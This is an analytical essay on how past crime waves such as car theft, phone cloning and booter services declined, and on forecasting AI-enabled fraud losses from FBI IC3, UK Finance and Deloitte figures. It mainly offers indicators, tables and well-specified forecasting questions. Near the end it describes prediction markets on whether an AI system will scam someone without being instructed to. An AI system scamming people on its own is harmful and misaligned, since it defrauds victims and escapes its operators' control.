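Car theft and phone cloning each had a chokepoint, because thieves had to start the engine and cloners had to connect to a carrier's network. According to RCR Wireless, the American carriers' trade body credited the fall in phone fraud to an "arsenal of containment tools rather than a single magic bullet". Most of those tools worked at the network, so their variety is consistent with a chokepoint there. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, report that the industry's measures also virtually eliminated "tumbling", in which an altered phone transmitted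 stolen numbers at random. They saw little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud, though the industry's own figures for subscription fraud suggest somewhat more displacement.

Cutting offenders off from a service that few companies provide does little good if they can find another provider. Three banks served the sites behind 95% of spam advertising, but most sellers who lost an account opened one elsewhere.

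Crimes can also fall without a chokepoint. Thieves can get at the contents of a car in many ways, yet total vehicle crime in England and Wales, most of which did not involve taking the car, fell 78% between 1995 and 2013/14. Morgan and colleagues found much less clear evidence that security caused the fall in thefts from vehicles than that it caused the fall in thefts of vehicles.

### Who pays and who can act

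Phone carriers lost money on every cloned phone and could stop the cloning themselves, so they acted quickly. The liability shift for counterfeit cards gave shops a similar reason to buy chip terminals.

Car makers don't fit this pattern. They lost nothing when a thief took a customer's car, and one critic cited by Brown claimed that thefts helped them sell more cars. They acted after governments threatened to embarrass them and then changed the law. Regulation can therefore substitute for a liability rule.

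British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams since October 2024. Losses from these scams still rose 19% in 2025, according to UK Finance, although some of the scams had probably begun before the rule. A firm that must refund victims has a reason to prevent scams, but it still needs a way to tell a fake fund manager from a real one.

Firms that bear the losses from fraud also tend to stop reducing it once they can tolerate the cost. In the 1990s, a specialist at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, told RCR Wireless that phone fraud was unlikely to fall far below 1%, because managers would then put less energy and money into fighting it.

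### Coverage and what offenders can see

Offenders can get around a strong defence by moving to its gaps. American carriers at first adopted anti-cloning tools one by one. Cloners responded by stealing numbers in one city and selling the cloned phones in another, according to RCR Wireless' *CARRIERS COMBATING 'CLONE 'N ROAM' FRAUD IN MARKETS*. Someone in Miami could be using a number stolen in Louisville, and the Louisville carrier might not receive data on the calls.

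LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, fits this pattern poorly. Morgan and colleagues cite research by the economists Ayres and Levitt, who found that it reduced theft even though typically fewer than 2% of vehicles in an area had it five years after it went on sale there. At 2% coverage, a thief who steals 300 cars a year would take about six with a tracker, without knowing which ones. In Boston, car thefts fell from 1986, the year LoJack arrived, while violent crime kept rising until 1991. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Thefts in Miami rose for several years after LoJack was introduced, and in four of the ten states that had it, thefts had peaked before it went on sale.

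In Mexico, the LoJack tracker launched with great publicity on one popular car model in one state. Thefts of that model fell there but rose in neighbouring states, where the same cars had no tracker. Protecting a small share of targets can be enough to reduce crime if offenders cannot tell which ones are protected, but when they can tell, they choose the others. Fraudsters can learn fairly easily which banks let stolen money through, so a few careful banks are unlikely to protect the customers of the rest.

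### What arrests and warnings achieved

Arrests seldom ended a wave. The Spokesman-Review reported about 100 arrests a month for mobile phone fraud in Los Angeles at the height of cloning, but cloners made more phones, and dealers moved to outlying areas where fewer people recognised the crime.

The most careful measurements concern "booters", websites that charge customers a few dollars a month to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines an international operation in which police seized 49 booter web addresses in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. More than half of the first group came back, typically within a day, as did all of the second, typically within two days. The returning sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the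 first round of seizures, but for six weeks at most, and the second round made little difference.

A web address is easy to replace. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after police seized 15 booter sites in 2018, one of them reappeared at a new address, where the researchers' old login still worked.

British police had more lasting success with advertisements. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for warnings that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect ended soon after the advertisements did. Many booter customers are young and wrongly believe the service is legal, so they can learn from a warning. This approach is less suited to managers of scam compounds, who already know that fraud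 is a crime.

Arrests can still prevent large losses in individual cases. UK Finance says a specialist police unit funded by the finance industry prevented £273 million of losses in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than a quarter of what the unit has saved since 2004, which suggests a few large cases account for much of the total.

### Where AI-enabled fraud could be blocked

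An immobiliser protects one car, but no single device can protect every target of AI-enabled fraud, because offenders can use the same AI model to help with a romance scam, a false invoice and a kidnapping call.

Defenders in earlier waves seldom took away offenders' tools. After carriers introduced authentication, cloners' scanners could still pick up an analogue phone's identifying numbers, but those numbers alone no longer connected a call. The equivalent for AI-enabled fraud would be a step that scammers still have to complete however good their software becomes.

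The AI model itself is a possible place to intervene, because its developer can refuse requests and close accounts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Offenders mostly used mainstream AI products instead of ones built for crime, and the researchers saw encouraging evidence that the products' safeguards limited harm. This gives a few companies some control for now, but gangs can also download models and run them privately. The posts go up to late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The posts also reveal little about the professional gangs that appear to carry out most fraud with cloned voices and faked video.

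Blocking calls or advertisements is less effective against fraud as a whole, because gangs can switch to another way of reaching victims, such as messages. Blocking either would still raise gangs' costs, particularly for those that need to contact thousands of people to find one who pays.

Nearly all gangs need accounts, whether to advertise, make calls or receive money. In 2025, British banks disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who let criminals use their bank accounts. AI threatens efforts to deny gangs accounts. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two fraud-detection companies say criminals are using deepfakes to pass identity checks when they open accounts.

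In fraud, the payment is the closest equivalent to driving the car away, because the money has to reach a place the criminal controls, whatever story the victim hears. Metal theft offers a precedent. It rose in England and Wales from 2009 to 2011, probably because world prices had risen. From 2012 the authorities made stolen metal harder to sell by restricting how scrapyards could pay for metal and stepping up enforcement. Thefts fell sharply, even though cable and lead were no harder to steal than before.

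Payments are still harder to protect than cars, because an immobiliser only has to recognise a key, whereas a bank has to judge whether its own customer has been deceived. Fraudsters can also take money by several routes. Japanese gangs sent couriers when bank transfers became difficult, and investment scammers ask for cryptocurrency.

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues compare a new cybercrime to a start-up, and ask what lets it begin, what helps it grow and what eventually limits it. Hughes and colleagues apply this approach to AI, and argue that the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and cashing out often keeps a cybercrime small. They found no market on the forums for AI agents that would do this work, although they would have expected one by then if agents were much use for it. So far, AI has helped fraudsters more with reaching and persuading people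 than with collecting their money. If agents learn to open accounts and move funds reliably, the payment step will become a much weaker defence against fraud.

### Objections to reasoning from past waves

Crime waves that ended are easier to find and study, so any collection of crime waves will make decline look more common than it is. The table includes three that have not halved, but its ten rows are not a random sample, so the seven that did halve do not imply a 70% chance that AI-enabled fraud will.

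A machine can easily check whether a key, phone or card is genuine, but judging whether a stranger is honest is much harder. Robocalls and trusted-payee scams, where defences failed, pose that harder problem, and so do AI-enabled investment and romance scams. This is the best reason to doubt that these AI-enabled scams will fall as cloning did. Spam is a partial counterexample, since filters learned to recognise dishonest messages from millions of examples. But romance scams may be harder to filter, because a scammer can chat harmlessly for weeks, while a spam message has to make its offer at once.

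Another objection is that crime in general was falling, as it was when British car theft began to fall. Crimes that fell without a similar change in other crimes provide better evidence. Thefts from the person in England and Wales rose 7% in the year to September 2013. Apple then introduced a lock that stopped thieves from reactivating stolen iPhones, and thefts from the person fell 24% over the next year, while trends in most other crimes hardly changed. Metal theft also fell without any visible change in other kinds of theft.

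Crime could also fall suddenly because it goes out of fashion among offenders. Morgan and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Paul Ormerod in which some people never commit crimes, some already do, and others join in when enough people around them are offending. Crime in this model can rise sharply and then collapse. The Hyundai and Kia thefts fit the model fairly well, since claims fell even for cars without the update. Gangs that run scams as a business are less likely to lose interest, so a similar collapse is unlikely in organised fraud.

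AI may also help offenders adapt faster. Thieves took years to learn to defeat steering locks, but a scammer with a chatbot can replace a failed script in minutes. Defences can now spread faster too. Apple's lock was on almost 80% of iPhones within three months, whereas immobilisers took years to spread. A bank can change its payment checks for every customer at once.

Who gains from this speed depends on what the defence checks. New wording can get a message past a filter, but it doesn't release a payment that the bank is holding. Brown suggests that security standards should specify performance, such as how long a lock must withstand an attack, so that thieves don't have a single design to crack and share. He also recommends products that makers can upgrade after sale. A good defence can last. In 2006, newer Australian cars with an approved immobiliser still had a theft rate 37% below that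 of similar cars without one, close to the 39% gap in 2000.

Scammers abroad have little to fear from the police, but neither did most car thieves, and immobilisers still stopped many of them. The bigger problem with borders is that they leave gaps in protection, as they did for copied British cards. A country can close part of such a gap by making its own banks and phone companies check what crosses the border.

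### Three paths for AI-enabled fraud

Different kinds of AI-enabled fraud may follow different paths at the same time.

**Contained.** If banks and cryptocurrency exchanges check most payments, and firms that can stop a fraud bear enough of its cost, attempts could keep growing while losses level off. The closest case is British card fraud since 2016. The amount banks prevented rose from £986 million to £1.33 billion, and total losses fell slightly even though the number of successful frauds doubled.

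**Displaced.** If defenders protect some routes and leave others open, losses will fall on the protected routes and rise on the others. Japan is the closest example. After losses fell in 2009, the gangs turned to couriers and later to posing as police officers, and losses eventually rose far above their earlier level. Similarly, businesses might learn to confirm every unusual payment by phone while investment scams on private messaging apps kept growing.

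AI-enabled fraud could persist at a high level for years if victims continue to bear most of the losses and no company has both the means and a strong reason to stop it. Robocalls are the closest comparison. There were still more than four billion a month five years after large carriers began signing calls. Even if fraud does persist, losses need not grow as fast as attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users turned to AI to mass-produce websites because each site was earning less, and the additional sites pushed an already crowded market closer to saturation. Scammers similarly compete for a limited number of people who have savings and will answer a stranger.

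## Early indicators and how to forecast from them

Official totals come too late to warn of a new wave. Click2Houston (2026) reported the FBI's figures for 2025 on 6 April 2026, so a fraud from January 2025 took about 15 months to appear in them. Forecasters therefore look for leading indicators, measurements that tend to change before reported losses do. The table lists nine candidates and their approximate delays, counted from the end of the period measured.

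| Indicator | Where to find it | Delay | What a rise would suggest | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted frauds per completed fraud | UK Finance, security firms | 3–5 months | Defences are holding against more attacks | Banks estimate what they prevented, and leave out bank-transfer scams |
| Average loss per case | UK Finance, IC3 | 3–5 months | Offenders are finding richer victims or keeping them longer | A few huge losses |
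| Losses by scam type | UK Finance, IC3 | 3–5 months | Offenders are moving into that type | Late discovery, new categories |
| Prices of criminal tools and services | Security firms, forum research | Irregular | Tools are scarcer, or more criminals want them | Advertised prices, sellers who cheat buyers |
| Coverage of a defence | Regulators, manufacturers, insurers | Months to years | Offenders have fewer easy targets | Protection that people have but do not use |
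| Share of losses on hard-to-reverse payments | IC3 | 3–4 months | Victims will recover less | A label that covers any mention of cryptocurrency |
| New liability rules | Laws, regulators' notices | None | More firms have a reason to prevent fraud | Exemptions, weak enforcement |
| Insurers' prices and conditions | Policy terms | Up to a year | Insurers expect more claims | Competition between insurers |
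| Losses in less protected groups or countries | IC3, police, regulators | 3–5 months | Offenders are switching targets | Changes in which victims report or give their age |

### Which indicators moved first

Coverage, the share of targets that have a given protection, has the best record as an early indicator. Car thefts fell by at least a third in all seven nations in the five years after immobilisers reached about half of vehicles. Losses also fell after new liability rules, but the delay varied. Counterfeit losses on British cards peaked three years after the liability shift, whereas bank-transfer losses were about a fifth lower in the first year of mandatory refunds than in 2023.

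In Japan, a change in payment method was an early sign that fraud losses would rise. Gangs began sending couriers to collect cash around 2009, when losses were low. By 2014 losses were almost six times as high, though police had by then added fake investments to the category. Scammers in the United States now use couriers too. In 2025, IC3 received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collected gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, rose 58% to $389 million. Each method accounts for less than 2% of reported losses, but a bank has little chance of reversing either kind of payment.

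Cryptocurrency's overall share of losses is a less clear indicator. Victims lost $5.6 billion in cases involving cryptocurrency in 2023, according to ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams*. That was 45% of IC3's total. The share rose to about 56% in 2024 and fell to 54% in 2025, while total losses kept growing.

Scam attempts may rise before losses do, but the evidence is thin. BioCatch reported a 62% rise in attempted scams at nine British institutions in 2025. Authorised push payment (APP) losses rose 19% that same year and another 22% in the first half of 2026. Some large retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, according to Fortune (2025), but this single figure doesn't show whether such calls are increasing, and retailers may not know which callers are artificial.

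The prices criminals pay for tools and services, and the terms insurers offer, are only plausible indicators, since none of the earlier waves provides data over time to test them on. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) says one person can run a polished scam operation for as little as $60 a month. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software, and the price alone doesn't show how many people buy the tools or make money with them. Tracking the price of the same service over time would be more useful. For example, if the price of a bank account in someone else's name doubled, banks might be getting better at closing such accounts.

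Changes in reporting can look like changes in who is targeted. Losses reported to IC3 by people aged 60 and over rose 59% in 2025, compared with 26% overall. But phishing complaints from this age group rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. Phishers are unlikely to have shifted to older people so suddenly, so IC3 probably now records the age of more complainants. Complaints without an age still accounted for roughly $4.2 billion of losses in 2025, more than the $2.9 billion rise among older people.

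### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud that IC3 tracks for exposure to AI, then assumed a growth rate for each type in three scenarios.

The starting figure is almost the same as IC3's 2023 total for internet crime of every kind, with or without AI. The projection therefore works best as a forecast of total losses. The table compares IC3's figures with steady growth of 34% a year, the rate needed to get from $12.3 billion to $40 billion. (Deloitte gives the rate as 32%.)

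| Year | Steady path to $40 billion | All losses reported to IC3 | AI-related losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3bn | $12.5bn | – |
| 2024 | $16.5bn | $16.6bn | – |
| 2025 | $22.2bn | $20.9bn | $0.9bn |
| 2026 | $29.8bn | – | – |
| 2027 | $40.0bn | – | – |

Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion by 2027 has tracked total losses well so far, but losses would now have to grow 38% a year to reach it, and they have not grown that fast since 2022. According to Biometric Update, Deloitte's conservative scenario was about $22 billion by 2027. Losses will pass that if they grow by a total of just over 5% in two years.

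Deloitte's projection cannot be scored as a forecast of losses caused by AI, because nobody measures those losses. The projection and the $893 million labelled AI-related count different things, so the 25-fold gap between them does not show that Deloitte was wrong.

Deloitte's forecast for email fraud can be read in at least three ways, which differ widely in how much losses would have to grow. Deloitte estimated that losses from AI-assisted email fraud "could total about US$11.5 billion by 2027" if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. If that figure covers all business email compromise in a single year, losses would have to nearly quadruple from $3.05 billion in 2025. If it is a running total from 2023, losses had already reached $8.8 billion by the end of 2025 and would pass $11.5 billion in 2026 at the current rate. If it covers only complaints that mention AI, losses in 2025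 were $30 million.

Deloitte later forecast that American APP losses would grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario. That is growth of 16% or 22% a year, slower than the recent growth in IC3's total. The 2024 figure is itself an estimate, so a fair test of the forecast would require Deloitte to estimate 2028 losses by the same method.

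### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) announced the results of a two-day workshop in February 2019. There, 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies rated 18 possible crimes on harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers added harm to profit, and achievability to difficulty of defeat, then ranked each crime by the lower of the two sums. A crime therefore ranked near the top only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed.

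The workshop participants ranked fake audio and video of real people first. They imagined criminals posing as people's children on video calls to their elderly parents. Tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail were also in the top six. Criminals have since used all three methods, so the participants anticipated techniques well.

It was worse at predicting which crimes would cause the largest losses. Investment scams accounted for 71% of AI-related losses reported to IC3 in 2025, but neither investment nor romance fraud was among the 18 crimes. In early 2019, no chatbot could keep up the long, fluent conversations that these scams require. Extortion produced 1,764 AI-related complaints, more than any other listed type except investment, but only $2.9 million in losses.

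The ranking gave no dates, amounts or probabilities, so it cannot be scored as a forecast. It was also meant to help policymakers act before new crime harvests began, and a warning that leads someone to prevent a crime can look mistaken afterwards.

### Forecasts with a number and a date

*Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022), a question on the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open, is much easier to score. In May 2022 the platform asked whether IC3 would report at least $9.0 billion in losses for that year, up from $6.9 billion in 2021. The 35 people who answered gave a final combined probability of 81%, and IC3 reported $10.3 billion.

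A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The crowd scored (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But one question is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because a crowd that forecast 95% would have scored even better, whether or not it had good reason to be that confident. Judging whether people's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time takes many questions.

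Individual forecasts of the same total have had mixed results. A blogger, scobbs (2025), in *2024 sets a record for cybercrime losses*, had predicted $14.5 billion for 2024 a month before IC3 published $16.6 billion, so the forecast was 13% too low. The next one, that losses for 2025 would exceed $20 billion, came true, according to scobbs (2026), in *Internet crime losses triple in three years*. (Losses had in fact doubled in three years, as the text of the post says.)

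A simple benchmark is to assume that losses will grow by the same percentage as they did the year before. This forecast would have been 10% too high for 2022, 23% too high for 2023, 9% too low for 2024 and 6% too high for 2025. A more elaborate forecast should be more accurate.

Forecasters also have to choose among very different totals for fraud losses. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) compares the $15.9 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025 with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The lower figure comes from 3 million reports to the FTC, an average of $5,300 each. IC3's average was $20,699, partly because IC3 also receives reports from businesses that have lost large payments. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) scales up IC3's total to account for unreported crime and gets $148 billion. A forecast that "fraud losses will reach $100 billion" could therefore have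 come true long ago or still be decades away, depending on the source used.

### AI-related losses in the FBI's 2026 report

IC3 will probably publish its figures for 2026 in April 2027, since it published the last three reports in April. Its AI figure has two parts:

AI-related losses = all reported losses × share from complaints that mention AI

In 2025 this was 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses, or $893 million. If total losses again grow 26%, to $26.3 billion, and the share doubles to 8.6%, the 2026 figure will be about $2.3 billion. Journalists could then report that AI fraud had risen by 150%, even if scammers had used AI no more than before. Growth in total losses alone would have added only about $230 million.

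The share itself depends on what scammers do and on what victims write:

share mentioning AI = (share of losses where scammers used AI × how often those victims mention it) + (share where they did not × how often those victims mention it anyway)

The table uses invented rates that reproduce the 2025 share.

| Hypothetical case | Scammers used AI | Victims mention it when used | Victims mention it when not used | Share mentioning AI | AI-related losses |
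|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 7% | 1.6% | 4.3% | $0.9bn |
| 2026, more AI | 75% | 7% | 1.6% | 5.7% | $1.5bn |
| 2026, more mentions | 50% | 14% | 3.2% | 8.6% | $2.3bn |

In this example, doubling victims' tendency to mention AI raises the figure more than a large increase in scammers' use of AI does. Even the first column measures only how widely scammers use AI, not how much AI adds to losses.

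Several checks can help separate labelling from real growth when the report comes out:

- Compare the growth of each scam type with the growth of its AI share. If AI is making investment scams more successful, total investment losses should speed up too. They grew 44% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. A jump in the AI share with no change in that trend would point to labelling.
- Look at the average loss. AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 in 2025, nearly twice the overall average. If many more people start mentioning AI in passing, complaints should grow faster than losses and the average should fall.
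- Watch for changes to the complaint form or to IC3's definition. A new tick-box could raise the count overnight.
- See whether other sources agree. More AI in scammers' own messages, or in cases that banks investigate, would be better evidence than more complaints.

A reasonable central forecast for 2026 is $1.6 billion, with an 80% chance of falling between $0.9 billion and $3.0 billion. The central figure assumes that total losses grow by about a quarter and that the AI share rises to about 6%. The share will probably rise because the public is hearing more about AI scams and many investment victims have not yet realised that AI might be involved.

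The slower growth of the cryptocurrency label is a reason not to expect the share to double. Cryptocurrency's share of losses rose from about 37% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 56% in 2024, a relative increase of no more than about a quarter in either year. But that label was already well established, and a new label covering a small share of losses can grow faster.

The low end of the range allows for the total to grow 10% with no change in the share, which would give $1.0 billion, or for IC3 to apply the label more strictly. The high end allows for the total to grow 40% with a share of 10%, which would give $2.9 billion. This forecast puts the chance of reaching $2.3 billion at a little over one in five and the chance of falling below the 2025 level at about one in ten.

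### Distress and kidnapping calls

Americans reported losing $2.7 million to emergency scams in 2024 and just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. Extending that trend would give more than $9 million for 2026. But percentage changes in such small totals are a poor basis for forecasting, because one family's $1 million loss would raise the 2025 figure by a fifth.

Other small categories in IC3's reports show how unstable such totals can be.

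| Losses reported to IC3 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | $1.2m | $1.4m | $19.4m |
| Botnets | $22.4m | $8.9m | $13.9m |
| Copyright and counterfeit goods | $7.6m | $8.7m | $26.7m |
| Harassment and stalking | $9.7m | $10.6m | $27.7m |
| Business email compromise | $2,947m | $2,770m | $3,047m |

Malware losses rose fourteenfold in 2025, although complaints only doubled. Losses in the four small categories typically rose by about a third a year, but the eight annual changes ranged from a 60% fall to malware's fourteenfold rise. Losses from business email compromise never changed by more than 10% in a year.

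These crimes have little in common with distress calls except the size of their totals, but they show roughly how much chance and reporting can move a small figure. A rise of about a third from $5 million gives a central forecast of roughly $7 million for 2026. The 80% range has to be wide, perhaps $3 million to $18 million, with about a 30% chance of at least $10 million. Even a total of $15 million would not show that voice cloning had grown sharply, because it probably includes losses to callers who used ordinary human voices.

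Virtual kidnapping is harder to forecast, since IC3 has no category for it. Local police counts could substitute, but they are small enough for chance to affect them heavily. If a city averages six cases a year, it will have eight or more in about one year in four, and four or fewer slightly more often. Cases could therefore double from four to eight without any change in the underlying rate. Adding up several years or cities gives a steadier count, provided the police forces define the crime the same way.

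For both crimes, forecasting whether losses will pass a fixed amount is more useful than forecasting percentage growth. The forecast should also allow for the possibility that no figure will be published, since IC3 gave the 2025 distress total only in one sentence of its AI chapter.

### Questions that can be settled

Some predictions cannot be checked. Fortune (2026) describes a forecast by the credit-reporting company Experian that bots with "high emotional IQs" would run romance and family-emergency scams in 2026. One such bot would arguably be enough to make the forecast true, and nobody has said how many there would have to be for it to matter.

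A more careful example is Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI system scam someone*, which covers scams an AI system commits without explicit instructions. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a prediction market that settles the same way, defines a scam and requires both a loss of at least $500 in 2025 dollars and credible reports. At one point, its traders put the chance at 60%. The hardest condition to confirm is that nobody told the system to scam people. Because the question concerns AI acting on its own, a yes would reveal little about losses to criminals who use AI.

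A good forecasting question specifies its source, date and category, and how it will be resolved if a definition changes. The table shows how to do this for the AI figure.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI-related losses for 2026 be at least $1.6 billion? |
| Source | The first published version of IC3's annual report for 2026 |
| Category | The "AI Related" line in the main table of losses, for all ages |
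| Last date for forecasts | 31 March 2027 |
| Date of settlement | When the report appears, or 30 September 2027 at the latest |
| Changed definition | Use a figure under the old definition if IC3 gives one; otherwise cancel the question |
| No figure | Cancel the question |

A forecasting question needs to specify the exact table, because IC3's 2025 report gives two different totals for AI-related losses that also involved cryptocurrency. It also needs to specify the version, because organisations revise their figures. UK Finance revised its figure for 2024 APP losses, for example, so whether those losses exceeded £460 million depends on which version is used.

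Definitions do change. In its 2025 report, IC3 added a category for charity fraud and changed crimes against children from a crime type to a descriptor, which is a label that analysts add to a complaint of another type. After such a change, it is better to cancel a question than to settle it as "no", because a "no" would reward people for predicting low losses when the category had merely disappeared.

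The threshold should be an amount that informed people disagree about. Forecasters would learn almost nothing from a question on whether AI-related losses will exceed $100 million. Asking about three amounts at once, such as $0.9 billion, $1.6 billion and $3.0 billion, shows how uncertain each forecaster is as well as whether they expect high or low losses.

### Signs of each path

Losses to AI-enabled fraud could be contained, move elsewhere or persist at a high level. The table lists observations that should make each path seem more likely, with recent evidence on each.

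| Observation | Path it favours | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Banks stop more fraud while losses stay level | Contained | British banks stopped 11% more unauthorised fraud in 2025, but losses from all payment fraud rose 4% |
| The average loss keeps falling | Contained | It fell for years in British card fraud, but rose about 18% for unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026 |
| Platforms and phone companies have to share the cost | Contained | Australia has passed a law; British banks are still asking for one |
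| One scam type shrinks while a similar one grows | Displaced | In Britain, redirected payments fell £145m and trusted-payee scams rose £138m between 2021 and 2025 |
| Offenders turn to couriers, kiosks or payments abroad | Displaced | Losses through US cryptocurrency kiosks rose 58% in 2025 |
| Victims come from groups that defenders do not watch | Displaced | People in their thirties became the largest group of victims of Japan's false police calls |
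| Several large scam types grow quickly together | Persistent | US losses to investment, romance and government impersonation scams each rose more than 30% in 2025 |
| AI agents can open accounts and move stolen money | Persistent | Researchers had found no forum market for such agents by late 2025 |

How far an observation should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it is on one path than on the others. Suppose a forecaster gives American investment scams a 30% chance of being contained, a 40% chance of moving to other payment routes (displacement) and a 30% chance of persisting. Losses through kiosks then jump, and the forecaster considers such a jump twice as likely under displacement as on either other path. Doubling the 40% and rescaling the three figures to total 100% gives about 57% for displacement and 21% for each of the others.

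Forecasters should not treat related signs as independent evidence. The use of gold couriers and kiosk payments could both rise because banks are blocking more transfers, so seeing the second rise adds less information than seeing the first. Each forecast should also cover only one kind of fraud, since different kinds may follow different paths.
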